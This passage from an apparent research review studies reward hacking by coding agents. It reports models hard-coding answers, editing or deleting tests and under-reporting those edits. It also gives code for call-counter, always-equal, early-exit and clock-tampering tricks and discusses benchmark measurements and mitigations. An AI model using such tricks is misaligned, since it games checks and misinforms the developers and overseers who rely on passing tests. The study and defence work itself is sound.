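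A label based only on the model's actions wrongly counted all nine edits as false claims of success, even though the model had told the user about them. But the disclosure was sometimes incomplete, because the model described the edit as fixing a typo in the test. A developer who reads this learns that the test has changed and has reason to check the file, but may not realise that two tests contradicted each other and that somebody has to decide which one is right.

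Agents are not always so open. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave larger models contest problems with defective tests, and the models mentioned only 3 of 95 test-file edits in their submitted answers. Some versions of the experiment also included a tool for reporting suspected defects to an independent authority. In 98.7% of episodes where an agent filed a report, it neither hard-coded an answer nor edited a test. The agents that chose to report may already have been less inclined to cheat, so this figure alone doesn't show that the tool changed their behaviour. The tool does give an honest agent a useful option when it cannot pass a defective test.

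### Tests the agent wrote itself

Whether the agent had permission to edit a test is a less useful guide when the agent weakens a test it wrote itself. The edit leaves the developer's tests unchanged and doesn't affect grading that uses separate tests. If the agent had misread the task and written a wrong expected value, correcting it is ordinary debugging. But if the test was right and had found a real bug, weakening it removes the evidence of the bug, and the developer receives a broken program with passing tests that make it look correct.

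The tests an agent writes can be misleading even if it never edits them. *All Smoke, No Alarm* cites experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that recorded what the program did rather than what it should have done. For the broken `is_prime`, such a test would expect 9 to be prime because the function returns True. This test is identical to one whose expected value was changed, but it has no original version to restore.

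These tests caught 22.7% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted and that the benchmark's own tests missed, but they are a poor basis for deciding that the work is finished. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the verifier still failed the step 57% of the time. Zeng and colleagues argue that this happens because an agent bases its tests on its own reading of the specification, so the tests confirm a misreading instead of exposing it.

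In one example, an agent building a mail server wrote a test with a command's arguments in the wrong order, although the specification in its working directory gave the right order. The agent then changed the program to match the test, when it should have corrected the test.

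## Where each behaviour falls among the kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Hard-coding outputs seems to be extremal, since the agent finds unusual programs for which passing the tests no longer indicates correctness. Editing tests seems to be causal, since the agent sets the test result without improving the program. There are good arguments for both labels, but the labels depend on the choice of optimiser, and a few tricks are hard to classify at all.

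### The four kinds and their models

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator wants a goal, G, to be high but can observe only a metric, M, so it accepts every state in which M reaches a threshold. In the primality example, the developer is the regulator, a state is a submitted program, G is how correct the program is, M is the number of tests it passes, and the threshold is five. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization breaks the statistical relationship between M and G.

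The regressional kind needs nothing more than an imperfect metric:

M = G + noise

A program with a high M probably has a high G, but it has probably been lucky too. In the invented example of 100 tasks, the two wrong programs that passed by luck are regressional failures. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how far to discount a high score when G and the noise both follow normal distributions:

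expected G = average G + (M − average M) × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

If the variance of G is three times that of the noise, a program that scores 8 points above average on M has an expected G only 6 points above average. Expected G still rises with M, so this effect alone never makes harder optimization counterproductive.

In an extremal failure, selecting for a high M leads to states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between M and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms, one of which is model insufficiency, where the metric is a simplification that works only over the observed range. Their formula, M = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ), appears to represent a linear approximation that uses the goal's value and slope at an observed state sᵢ and leaves out the higher-order terms. Gao and colleagues give an example from reward models, which learn to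 score answers as people would. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit.

The other form is a change of regime, where a different relationship holds beyond some value *a*:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

The two C compilers from SpecBench fit this formula well if the held-out score is used as G. The genuine compiler has a 10-point gap, so x is −10. The table of stored outputs has a 97-point gap, so y is −97.

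Causal failures require someone to intervene, whereas extremal failures can arise from selection alone. The regulator might intervene on a shared cause of goal and metric, for example by training students in test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between their scores on two different tests. The regulator might also fix a variable between goal and metric, so that the two vary independently. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric M directly and changes nothing else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates causal failures with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

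Adversarial failures involve a second actor, the agent, whose aims differ from the regulator's and who may exploit the regulator's metric without any encouragement. In one of the paper's models, the regulator uses the metric M_R = G_R + X. The agent knows this and selects states in advance by its own metric, M_A = G_A · X. This ties X to the agent's goal, so when the regulator later selects for a high M_R, it partly selects for what the agent wants.

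The regulator may also create the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The reward changes what the agent wants:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R

### The case for two different kinds

If a developer generates random programs by the billion and keeps those that pass all five primality tests, they will eventually keep a lookup table. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because selecting hard enough for passing programs is sufficient. The same procedure can never produce an edited test, because it varies only the programs.

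The main reason to call special-casing extremal is that it doesn't change the reward for any program. The agent only moves to a program that earns a high reward without being correct. Gao and colleagues similarly describe overfitting in general as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite set of samples and the goal includes performance on everything else.

Test editing, by contrast, matches the definition of metric manipulation. The `is_prime` that calls every odd number prime doesn't match three of the expected values. When the agent changes those values, M rises from 2 to 5 while G stays the same.

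The extremal label is less secure than the causal one, for two reasons. First, the regime-change formula puts the boundary at a value of M, but a lookup table and a correct `is_prime` both score five out of five, so the table is extreme only in the kind of program it is. We can still call this extremal if "region" means a region of possible programs, as the paper's wording allows. Second, an agent writes a program deliberately rather than drawing one at random, which looks more like an intervention than a selection.

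### Cobra effects and the teacher

One objection is that both behaviours are adversarial, because the developer rewards the agent for passing tests and the agent then pursues passes at the expense of correct software. On this view, hard-coding outputs and editing tests are both cobra effects.

However, the paper divides cobra effects into two kinds, which separates the two behaviours again. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent applies selection pressure to the regulator's metric, which produces extremal failures or makes regressional ones worse. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes another cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or assumed to be constant. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. Test editing fits the normal effect closely, because a developer who reads "OK" as evidence of a correct program assumes that the tests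 have stayed constant. Special-casing fits the non-causal effect, because the developer expected the program to change.

The cobra story complicates this division. The bred cobras were dead, and an official could count them accurately. Likewise, a hard-coded program's passes are real but come from a source the developer didn't have in mind. An agent that edits tests is more like a clerk who writes a false number in the ledger. Yet the paper uses cobra breeding as its model for the normal effect, so special-casing arguably belongs there too, with the stored answers as the overlooked cause. The answer depends on what the developer's picture of the situation includes. If it includes the program's whole text, the agent has changed nothing outside it. If it includes only how well the program's general method identifies primes, the stored answers are an additional cause of passing.

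Manheim and Garrabrant's example of metric manipulation is a teacher who changes students' test scores. Changing the scores does not improve learning, and it makes them useless as a measure of learning, or less useful if the teacher changes only some of them. In a footnote, they add that the example assumes the teacher is the regulator, and that a teacher who is an agent is a different case.

The same distinction applies to code. A developer who rewrites a failing test just to see "OK" is like the teacher as regulator, and the failure is causal. If a coding agent makes the same change because the developer rewards passes, it is like a teacher whose school pays for high scores, and the failure is adversarial, even though the edited file is identical in both cases.

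### Training process or trained agent

The training algorithm is a third candidate for the optimiser. Suppose in a group of eight episodes, one passes with a lookup table, one passes with edited tests, and six fail. Both passing episodes get the same advantage, and the algorithm has no information to distinguish them. It only selects among episodes, some of which contain test edits made by the agent.

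Seen this way, test editing becomes extremal as well. In ordinary episodes, a pass usually comes from a working program, but hard selection can favour unusual episodes in which it comes from a changed test. The labels therefore depend on whom we treat as the optimiser:

| Optimiser | Special-casing | Test editing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, using the agent as a tool | Extremal | Causal (metric manipulation) |
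| The trained agent, responding to the developer's reward | Adversarial (non-causal cobra effect) | Adversarial (normal cobra effect) |
| The training process, selecting among episodes | Extremal | Extremal |

Demski and Garrabrant find the same ambiguity in agents that seize control of the source of their reward. They say we might call this extremal, because typical actions leave the source alone while the highest-scoring actions tend to interfere with it. We might also call it causal, because the intervention breaks a correlation that used to hold. They leave open whether this behaviour belongs to one of the four kinds, to a fifth, or to something else.

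They also explain that selection can produce an adversary, because a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include some candidates that follow adversarial strategies. The rows of the table can therefore describe the same event at different levels, with a training process that selects and a trained agent that manipulates.

Whether an agent is adversarial also depends on how strictly we define the word. Gao and colleagues reserve it for a model that "actively manipulates the proxy", and in 2022 they judged their models too weak for such strategies. Taken literally, that description fits an agent that rewrites a test to hide a failure. If the agent must also have lasting aims of its own, an edited test is weak evidence that it is adversarial, because training could have reinforced the edit as a habit.

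### Is "adversarial" too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about the four kinds, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It adds that this category is defined by the presence of agents, whereas at least the regressional and extremal kinds are defined statistically, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. Coding agents illustrate the complaint about breadth, because "adversarial" covers a lookup table, a deleted test and almost anything else a rewarded agent might do.

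The post tentatively suggests some subdivisions. One is the unforeseen maximum, where the highest-scoring outcome isn't the one the designer wanted. Special-casing comes close to this, since a lookup table scores as high as a correct program. Another is corrupted information, where the agent has so much influence over reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than achieving the goal. Harmful test editing fits this description. The author is unsure where the boundary lies and asks whether executives who inflate an earnings report to get a bonus belong in the same group.

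In a reply to the post, one of the 2018 paper's two authors accepts that its adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also says that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" is a label for who caused the failure and why, while "extremal" and "causal" are labels for how the measure failed, so an incident can have a label of each kind.

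### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

A simpler division from reinforcement learning research avoids some of these problems. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter split reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward function, and reward tampering, where it changes the reward function. Anthropic compares tampering to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Special-casing is reward gaming, and harmful test editing is reward tampering.

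The underlying paper develops the division formally. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, and the reward is

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

The intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the weights are part of the grid, and the agent can flip their signs by stepping on certain squares. An agent that only maximises reward sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. In another version, the agent leaves the weights alone but covers its camera view with fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call the first behaviour "reward function tampering". They call the second "RF-input tampering" because the reward function works properly but receives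 false information.

Whether test editing changes the reward function or falsifies its input depends on what counts as the reward function. If the reward function is the tests and runner together, editing a test changes the function. If it is only the final step that turns the runner's report into a 1 or a 0, the tests and runner are more like the camera, and editing them falsifies the input. Everitt and colleagues accept this dependence and say that nobody can identify reward function tampering without first deciding which part of the environment counts as the reward function. On either choice, test editing counts as tampering and storing answers in the program counts as gaming.

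Their definition also excludes legitimate edits from tampering. The user expects the reward function to match the intended one under certain conditions, and an agent tampers with the reward function only if it breaks one of them. A developer who asks an agent to update outdated tests expects the tests to change, so an honest update breaks none of these conditions.

The distinction matters because a remedy for tampering may not prevent gaming. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. Such an agent would gain nothing by changing the test for 9 to expect True, because the odd-number function still fails the current test. A lookup table would still earn full marks, because it passes all the current tests. In the grid experiment, a standard agent quickly learned to tamper, while one built on this principle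 did not. However, the proposal assumes that the agent plans this way, and coding agents trained only on their final scores are not guaranteed to do so.

The vocabulary is not entirely settled. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as satisfying an objective's literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Anthropic treats reward tampering as one instance of it, and even Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a variety of gaming. "Gamed the tests" may therefore refer to either hard-coding outputs or editing tests.

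### What did the agent change?

For many incidents, one question is enough to separate the two behaviours: did the agent change the program, the check, or the flow of information between them? Information flow here means what the program can learn about the tests while it runs, and what the runner and grader learn about the program. Five borderline acts show where the question works and where it doesn't:

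| Act | What changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Output depends on a call counter | Program | Special-casing |
| Returned object equals anything | Program, which supplies the test's comparison | Undecided |
| Program ends the test process early | Check, which never finishes | Tampering |
| Agent alters the clock in a timed task | Check, which measures the wrong time | Tampering |
| Program reads expected answers while running | Information flow | Undecided |

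Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) give real examples of call counters and always-equal objects in *ImpossibleBench*. The benchmark's tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. They give each trick its own category, separate from special-casing and modifying tests.

A call counter lets a program give different answers to the same input. This one passes all five primality tests without looking at the number:

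```python
calls = 0

def is_prime(n):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return calls in (2, 3)
```

Python's unittest library runs the tests in alphabetical order of their names, here 1, 17, 2, 20, 9. The second and third calls should return True, and they do. In a random order, the two primes would come second and third only one time in ten, so shuffling the tests will usually expose the trick.

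A program that counts how often it is called can pass tests that contradict each other, which is impossible for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. In Zhong and colleagues' example, a test expected two different database names from identical settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised those settings, counted the calls and returned the second name on the second call. The agent changed only the program, and the tests compared its outputs properly, so this is special-casing that uses the position of a call as part of the input.

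Always-equal objects are harder to place. When a Python test checks whether two values are equal, the values themselves can define what "equal" means. Suppose the primality tests had the form `assertEqual(is_prime(9), False)`. This program would pass every one of them:

```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def is_prime(n):
    return Anything()
```

A test from Django required one error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that was equal to any string.

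One argument for calling this special-casing is that the agent edits only the program, and custom equality is a normal feature of Python. The runner also reports the comparison correctly, since the object equals False by its own definition. Making the test files read-only stops test edits, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it does not stop this trick.

On the other hand, the program stores no answers and doesn't need to recognise any input, so new inputs in the same kind of test won't expose it. A pass is as uninformative as if the agent had weakened every assertion. The object resembles Everitt and colleagues' fake diamonds in front of the camera. The classification stays undecided because the comparison code is in the program but acts as part of the check. The Lua interpreter that ignored failed assertions would raise the same problem. Developers can at least detect this version with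 a different assertion. The original tests use `assertFalse` for 1, 9 and 20, and these would fail because Python treats the object as true.

One of o3's solutions combines both tricks. A Django test required two fields to be unequal at first and equal later. The model wrote a comparison that set a hidden flag when the test sorted the fields, and the flag changed the result of the next equality check. Because the program distinguishes one stage of the test from another, it is closer to special-casing than an object that always equals everything is.

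Ending the test process early is easier to classify. It is tampering, even if the agent can edit only the program, because the program stops the check from running and sends the grader a false signal. An `is_prime` that calls Python's `os._exit(0)` ends the process with the exit code for success before pytest can report a result. The textbook reward function described earlier would then return 1, although no test has compared an answer. Restoring the original tests wouldn't help, since the program would stop them again. A grader that also requires a report of five completed tests would catch it.

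When a task is scored by how many seconds a program takes, an agent can replace the clock function with one that always returns the same time. The scoring code subtracts the start time from the end time and gets zero, however slow the program is. Zhong and colleagues mention that METR found o3 altering a time function in this way to cheat the scoring. This is tampering because the agent falsifies the measurement, whether the altered function is in the program's files or the runner's. Programmers often use a fixed time to test date calculations, which is legitimate because that clock isn't used to score speed.

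A program that reads the expected answers while it runs changes neither the tests nor the runner. It might open the test file, find the line containing the number it was given, and return the expected answer from that line. The test file then works like a lookup table that grows when the developer adds tests, so the program fails only when it can't read the answers.

Whether this is special-casing or tampering depends on what the developer allowed the program to read, which developers seldom state. An agent is usually allowed to read the test file while writing the program, and a program that opens the same file later doesn't clearly break a rule. If the developer had blocked access to the answers and the program got around the block, "tampering" would be the better word, because the check relied on the program not having that access. If the file was left readable, the act is closer to special-casing.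 Without a record of what was allowed, a reader can't tell from the code alone which it was.

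## Experiments that measure which of the two agents choose

An agent that cannot pass the tests honestly can hard-code the expected outputs, edit the tests or admit failure. Since October 2025, researchers have run several experiments that allow all three and record which one the agent chooses. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured between visible and held-out test scores can't show which one it chose.

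### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong and colleagues released ImpossibleBench in October 2025. Its tests contradict the task description, so they count every pass as cheating.

Each task comes in two versions. The one-off version changes a single expected value. For example, a test might expect `is_prime(9)` to return True. The conflicting version keeps the original assertion and adds another that contradicts it, so `is_prime(9)` would have to return both False and True.

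The team built 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team ran the altered tests on the original developers' fix and on an empty patch, and dropped any that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The team couldn't check the contest problems this way because they had no standard solutions.

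Eight models from 2025 attempted the tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, they could read and edit the test files, and they received feedback whenever a submission failed. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

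GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off contest problems, where the models had no tools and so couldn't edit any tests. The lack of tools doesn't seem to explain this low rate, because Gabor and colleagues report a rate of around 0% for GPT-5 in the version with tools.

Some passing solutions are hard to classify as cheating. One Django task was to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test passed only if the outdated name took precedence when a user supplied both it and the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the outdated name and justified this as backward compatibility. It did not edit the tests or hard-code an output. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

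### The method depends on the model and the test

To find out how the models cheated, the team had Claude Opus 4 sort the transcripts of successful hacks into four methods: test editing, special-casing, call counters and always-equal objects. On the SWE-bench tasks, the choice of method differed sharply by developer:

| Models | One wrong expected value | Two contradictory assertions |
|---|---|---|
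| OpenAI's models | Mostly special-casing | GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in over 14% of hacks |
| Claude models and Qwen3-Coder | Mostly test editing | Over 79% test editing |

The shift among OpenAI's models makes sense given how the tests work. A program can match a single wrong expected value with one extra branch. Contradictory assertions are harder to satisfy, because the program has to return an object that equals anything or tell the two checks apart, for example by counting calls. In the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-4.1 wrote a branch that recognised a method name from the test and changed the object's behaviour from then on. Test editing works equally well in both versions, which may be why the Claude models did not change their approach.

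The sorting has some weaknesses. One model sorted all the transcripts, after the team had told it that every one was a successful hack. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that it contributed only 13 transcripts. The shares also don't show how often an agent tried two methods in the same episode.

### Taking away access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench tasks but gave the agents less access to the tests. In one set-up, the agents could read the test files but not change them, and the grader reverted any edits before scoring. In another, the agents couldn't see the tests at all.

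Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them, but it did not stop special-casing. Agents still did well on the original SWE-bench tasks under this restriction.

Opus 4.1's cheating rate fell once it could no longer edit tests, so special-casing was not a perfect substitute for test editing. The model must often have failed to switch to special-casing, which it may have been less willing or less able to do.

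Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. Counting these passes as hacks is questionable, since the agents never saw the tests.

The team recommends hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible. Read-only tests are easier, but developers who use them still have to check for special-casing.

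### When an honest solution exists

Gabor and colleagues published EvilGenie in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It is better suited to measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which can't be measured with impossible tasks. Of its 154 contest problems, 145 have sound tests and 9 have defective ones. Most of the defective tests accept only one of several correct answers.

Three commercial agents had ten minutes for each problem. The researchers used held-out tests, a search for changed test files, and language models acting as judges to flag suspicious episodes, which they then reviewed by hand:

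| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 sound problems** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests or runner | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Submitted a heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| **9 defective problems** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
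| Edited the tests or runner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Submitted a heuristic | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

Hard-coding was rare on sound problems and common on defective ones. Codex hard-coded only one answer in 145 attempts at sound problems, but did so on four of the nine defective ones. The percentages for the defective problems are very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for Codex is about 14% to 79%), but the contrast is still clear.

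Gabor and colleagues report six deletions in one passage and five in an appendix. Five is probably right, because the 3.4% in the table corresponds to five of 145 and there were no deletions on the defective problems. In every case Gemini had already passed the tests with a correct program. It seems to have mistaken the test file for one of its own temporary files, and in one transcript its initial plan included deleting the file at the end. The researchers classify this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

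The researchers count Gemini's one edit as a hack. The agent changed the test script to fix a perceived error in how the script handled input and output, and the edit also removed the time limit. Its final program was also correct under the original script. So none of the three agents got a wrong program past the tests by editing or deleting them.

The revised version also compares a series of models in one common set-up, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. There was no clear trend in hacking over time across all developers, but the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for hacking on sound problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on defective ones. The comparison combines hard-coding and test editing into one hacking rate per model, so it can't show whether the balance between them has changed.

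The researchers also warn that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A stronger model solves more of them and so has less reason to cheat, but it may still cheat on harder problems.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found some evidence that agents cheat more when the work is harder. The benchmark gives agents solvable, multi-step work such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Each step has a harder variant with more data, tighter limits and the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more on the harder variants. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%.

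ImpossibleBench gave the opposite result, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. Both findings can be right, because difficulty makes solving a task honestly less attractive when the task is solvable, whereas no honest solution can pass an impossible task, and difficulty only makes the remaining tests harder to satisfy.

Thaman sorts exploits into six categories, including tampering and special-casing. Tampering made up 19% of exploits and was the leading category for o3. Special-casing was one of the leading categories only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skipping or faking steps was the most common category overall, at 31%, but it has no close equivalent in a single programming task.

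These shares are a poor measure of how often agents combine the two behaviours. When a run falls into several categories, Thaman records them all but gives the run one primary label. Tampering has the highest priority and special-casing the lowest, so a run with both is labelled "tampering". The tampering category also includes actions other than test editing, such as changing the number of iterations in a speed measurement to make a program appear faster.

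The smaller rates in this benchmark also deserve some caution. Thaman reports ten instances for each family of six-step tasks, plus 35 chains of tasks per model. Even if every chain counted towards a single family, one exploit would be about 1% of that family's results, yet some reported rates are 0.4%. The larger differences between models are more convincing.

### How instructions change the choice

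Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting contest problems, all of which told the models not to modify the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt also told the models to stop if they found a flawed test and not to shape their code around it, which reduced GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

The models had no tools for editing tests in this set-up, so they cheated only in the program. A ban on test editing evidently did little to discourage this cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which later gave ImpossibleBench problems to thousands of agents, used a broader rule that forbade special-casing as well as changing, deleting or bypassing tests.

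On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, perhaps because agents cheated after honest attempts failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

In a study published in August 2026, Gomez tested instructions and a way out together, and counted hard-coding and test editing separately. Eight models from 2026 attempted each of EvilGenie's nine defective problems five times under each condition, for a total of 360 episodes per condition.

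A GPT-4o judge looked for hard-coding in each submitted program, and a separate check detected any change to the test files. If an episode contained both hard-coding and a test change, Gomez counted it only as a test edit.

| Condition | Hard-coding | Test edits | Episodes with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Short instruction in the prompt | 17 | 44 | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
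| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

The reporting tool alone reduced both behaviours by just over a third. The written policy cut hard-coding by 76% and test edits by 34%. With the short instruction, hard-coding fell by about two-thirds, but test edits became more common. Nearly all of that increase came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose test edits rose from 5 to 16.

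The wording may explain part of this. The short instruction defined reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution. An agent that solved the problem correctly and then repaired the faulty test was not reward hacking by that definition, so it may reasonably have concluded that the instruction didn't apply. The written policy included the same definition but also explicitly prohibited changing tests.

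None of the interventions made the agents noticeably worse at the problems. In independent checks, 50.6% of programs were correct without any intervention and 52.5% were correct with the policy and tool combined. Besides making a tool available, the combined prompt included an instruction that agents "must escalate rather than proceed" when the task conflicted with the policy, which may explain part of the improvement.

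The baseline rate of 23.6% is higher than it would be for a typical set of models, because Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that hacked in at least 8% of episodes. The six excluded models included Claude Opus 4.8 (6.7%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0%).

### Most of the test edits came from two models

It would be easy to conclude from these totals that test editing resists a written policy better than hard-coding does. But in the four main conditions, which exclude the short instruction, two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 test edits. Their results look very different from those of the other six models:

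| Condition | Gemini models: hard-coding | Gemini models: test edits | Other six: hard-coding | Other six: test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 9 | 27 | 41 | 8 |
| Written policy | 5 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Policy and tool | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

For the other six models, the policy eliminated test edits but left some hard-coding. It reduced Grok 4.5's test edits from 8 to 0, but its hard-coding only from 9 to 4. Across all the models, however, the policy reduced hard-coding more than test editing, in large part because the Gemini models edited tests more than the others and followed the policy less.

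The models also had different tools. OpenAI's three models lacked the text editor the others had, because its format was incompatible with their tool interface, and they made only 1 of the 95 test edits. They could still have changed the files through the command line. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 Code had the editor and made no test edits, so the missing editor can't explain every difference between models.

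### What the edits accomplished

A program may be correct even if its test file was changed. To check the programs themselves, Gomez had Claude Fable 5 write new checks for all nine problems from the problem statements alone. Fable 5 was also one of the models under study, so GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, independently wrote a second set. The two sets differed on some recorded results, but not on what made an answer correct.

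Of the 95 edits, 70 accompanied a correct program. Another 10 let a wrong program pass, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the remaining 15 cases, either the program was wrong and failed anyway, or the available record was inconclusive. The 70 edits count as reward hacking if it is defined by the act of changing the tests, but not if it is defined by the outcome. Gomez counts them because the agent changed the tests.

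The decline in test editing was mostly a decline in unauthorised repairs. Edits that accompanied a correct program fell from 30 without any intervention to 6 with the policy and tool, while edits that let a wrong program pass went from 2 to 3. The counts of harmful edits are too small to show an increase, but they give no sign that the interventions reduced them.

None of the three edits that the agents disclosed had let a wrong program pass. Two accompanied a correct program, and the other was among the 15 remaining cases. The agents often knew that something was wrong with the tests. Their reasoning or code comments mentioned a problem in 66% of a somewhat larger set of edits with correct programs.

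ImpossibleBench's cheating rate also counts both repairs to faulty tests and harmful hacks. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the altered test wrongly required a copied object to have a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to expect the same class and explained why. This broke an explicit rule against modifying tests, but it corrected the test. Gabor and colleagues point out that many hacks in ImpossibleBench are corrections of this kind and are arguably desirable apart from the broken rule.

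An agent that special-cases a wrong expected value leaves the test alone, as instructed, but makes the program wrong in at least one case. ImpossibleBench counts this the same as the scikit-learn edit, although a developer who wants correct software would usually prefer the edit.

### Two behaviours or one?

The data from Gomez contain a rare direct measurement of how often the two behaviours occur together. Of the 193 hacking episodes in the four main conditions, the agent hard-coded an answer without editing the tests in 98, edited the tests without the judge finding any hard-coding in 93, and did both in 2. Those 2 episodes came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

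The small overlap is weaker evidence for two separate behaviours than it looks, because it has less interesting explanations. An agent that has already made the tests pass by editing them has no reason to hard-code anything. The judge also evaluated only the final program, so it would have missed any hard-coding that an agent removed before editing the tests. Finally, the count uses a narrow definition of hard-coding. In at least 11 of the 93 episodes with only an edit, the judge classified the submitted program as a heuristic, which could be special-casing in Anthropic's broader sense.

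The differences between models are better evidence that agents don't all simply take whatever route leads to a pass. Claude models and GPT-5 favoured different methods when given the same altered SWE-bench tests and the same access. Claude Opus 4.1 also cheated less when it couldn't edit the tests, even though special-casing was still possible.

However, defective tests made both behaviours common. Agents rarely hard-coded answers or edited tests on EvilGenie's sound problems, and Gomez likewise found almost no hacking on nine sound problems included as a comparison. Some of the same remedies also worked against both behaviours. The reporting tool reduced them about equally, and combining the policy with the tool eliminated both in six of the eight models.

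The kind of defect in a test may influence which method an agent chooses. Gabor and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to correct a test that is plainly wrong than one that is merely too strict. This could explain why they saw so little editing on their defective problems when Zhong and colleagues saw so much. They also suggest that hard-coding rates were high on those problems because the hard-coded answer to an overly strict test is still correct, whereas in ImpossibleBench the agent has to hard-code an answer it can identify as wrong.

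The later results from Gomez don't fit this explanation very well. On the same nine problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the tests in 22 of its 45 episodes without any intervention, while four other models never edited a test in any of the main conditions. The defect gives an agent a reason to cheat, but how it cheats seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the defect.

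## How training on test results produces both behaviours

Given the same defective problems, some models hard-code answers and others edit the tests, so the models must already have different habits. They may have learned them during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to passing tests.

### When training strengthens a cheat

Training can strengthen a way of cheating if the agent is able to do it, tries it at least occasionally, and gets a higher reward for it than for its other attempts at the same task. A cheat therefore gains most where honest attempts fail. When every reward is 0 or 1 and *k* of *n* episodes pass, the advantage formula from earlier simplifies to

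advantage of a passing episode = √((*n* − *k*) / *k*)

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and edits the tests in one of those attempts. If all seven honest attempts fail, the edit produces the only pass and gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65. If six of the seven honest attempts succeed, the edit gets only √(1/7), or about +0.38. The update therefore reinforces the same edit seven times as strongly on the task the agent couldn't solve honestly.

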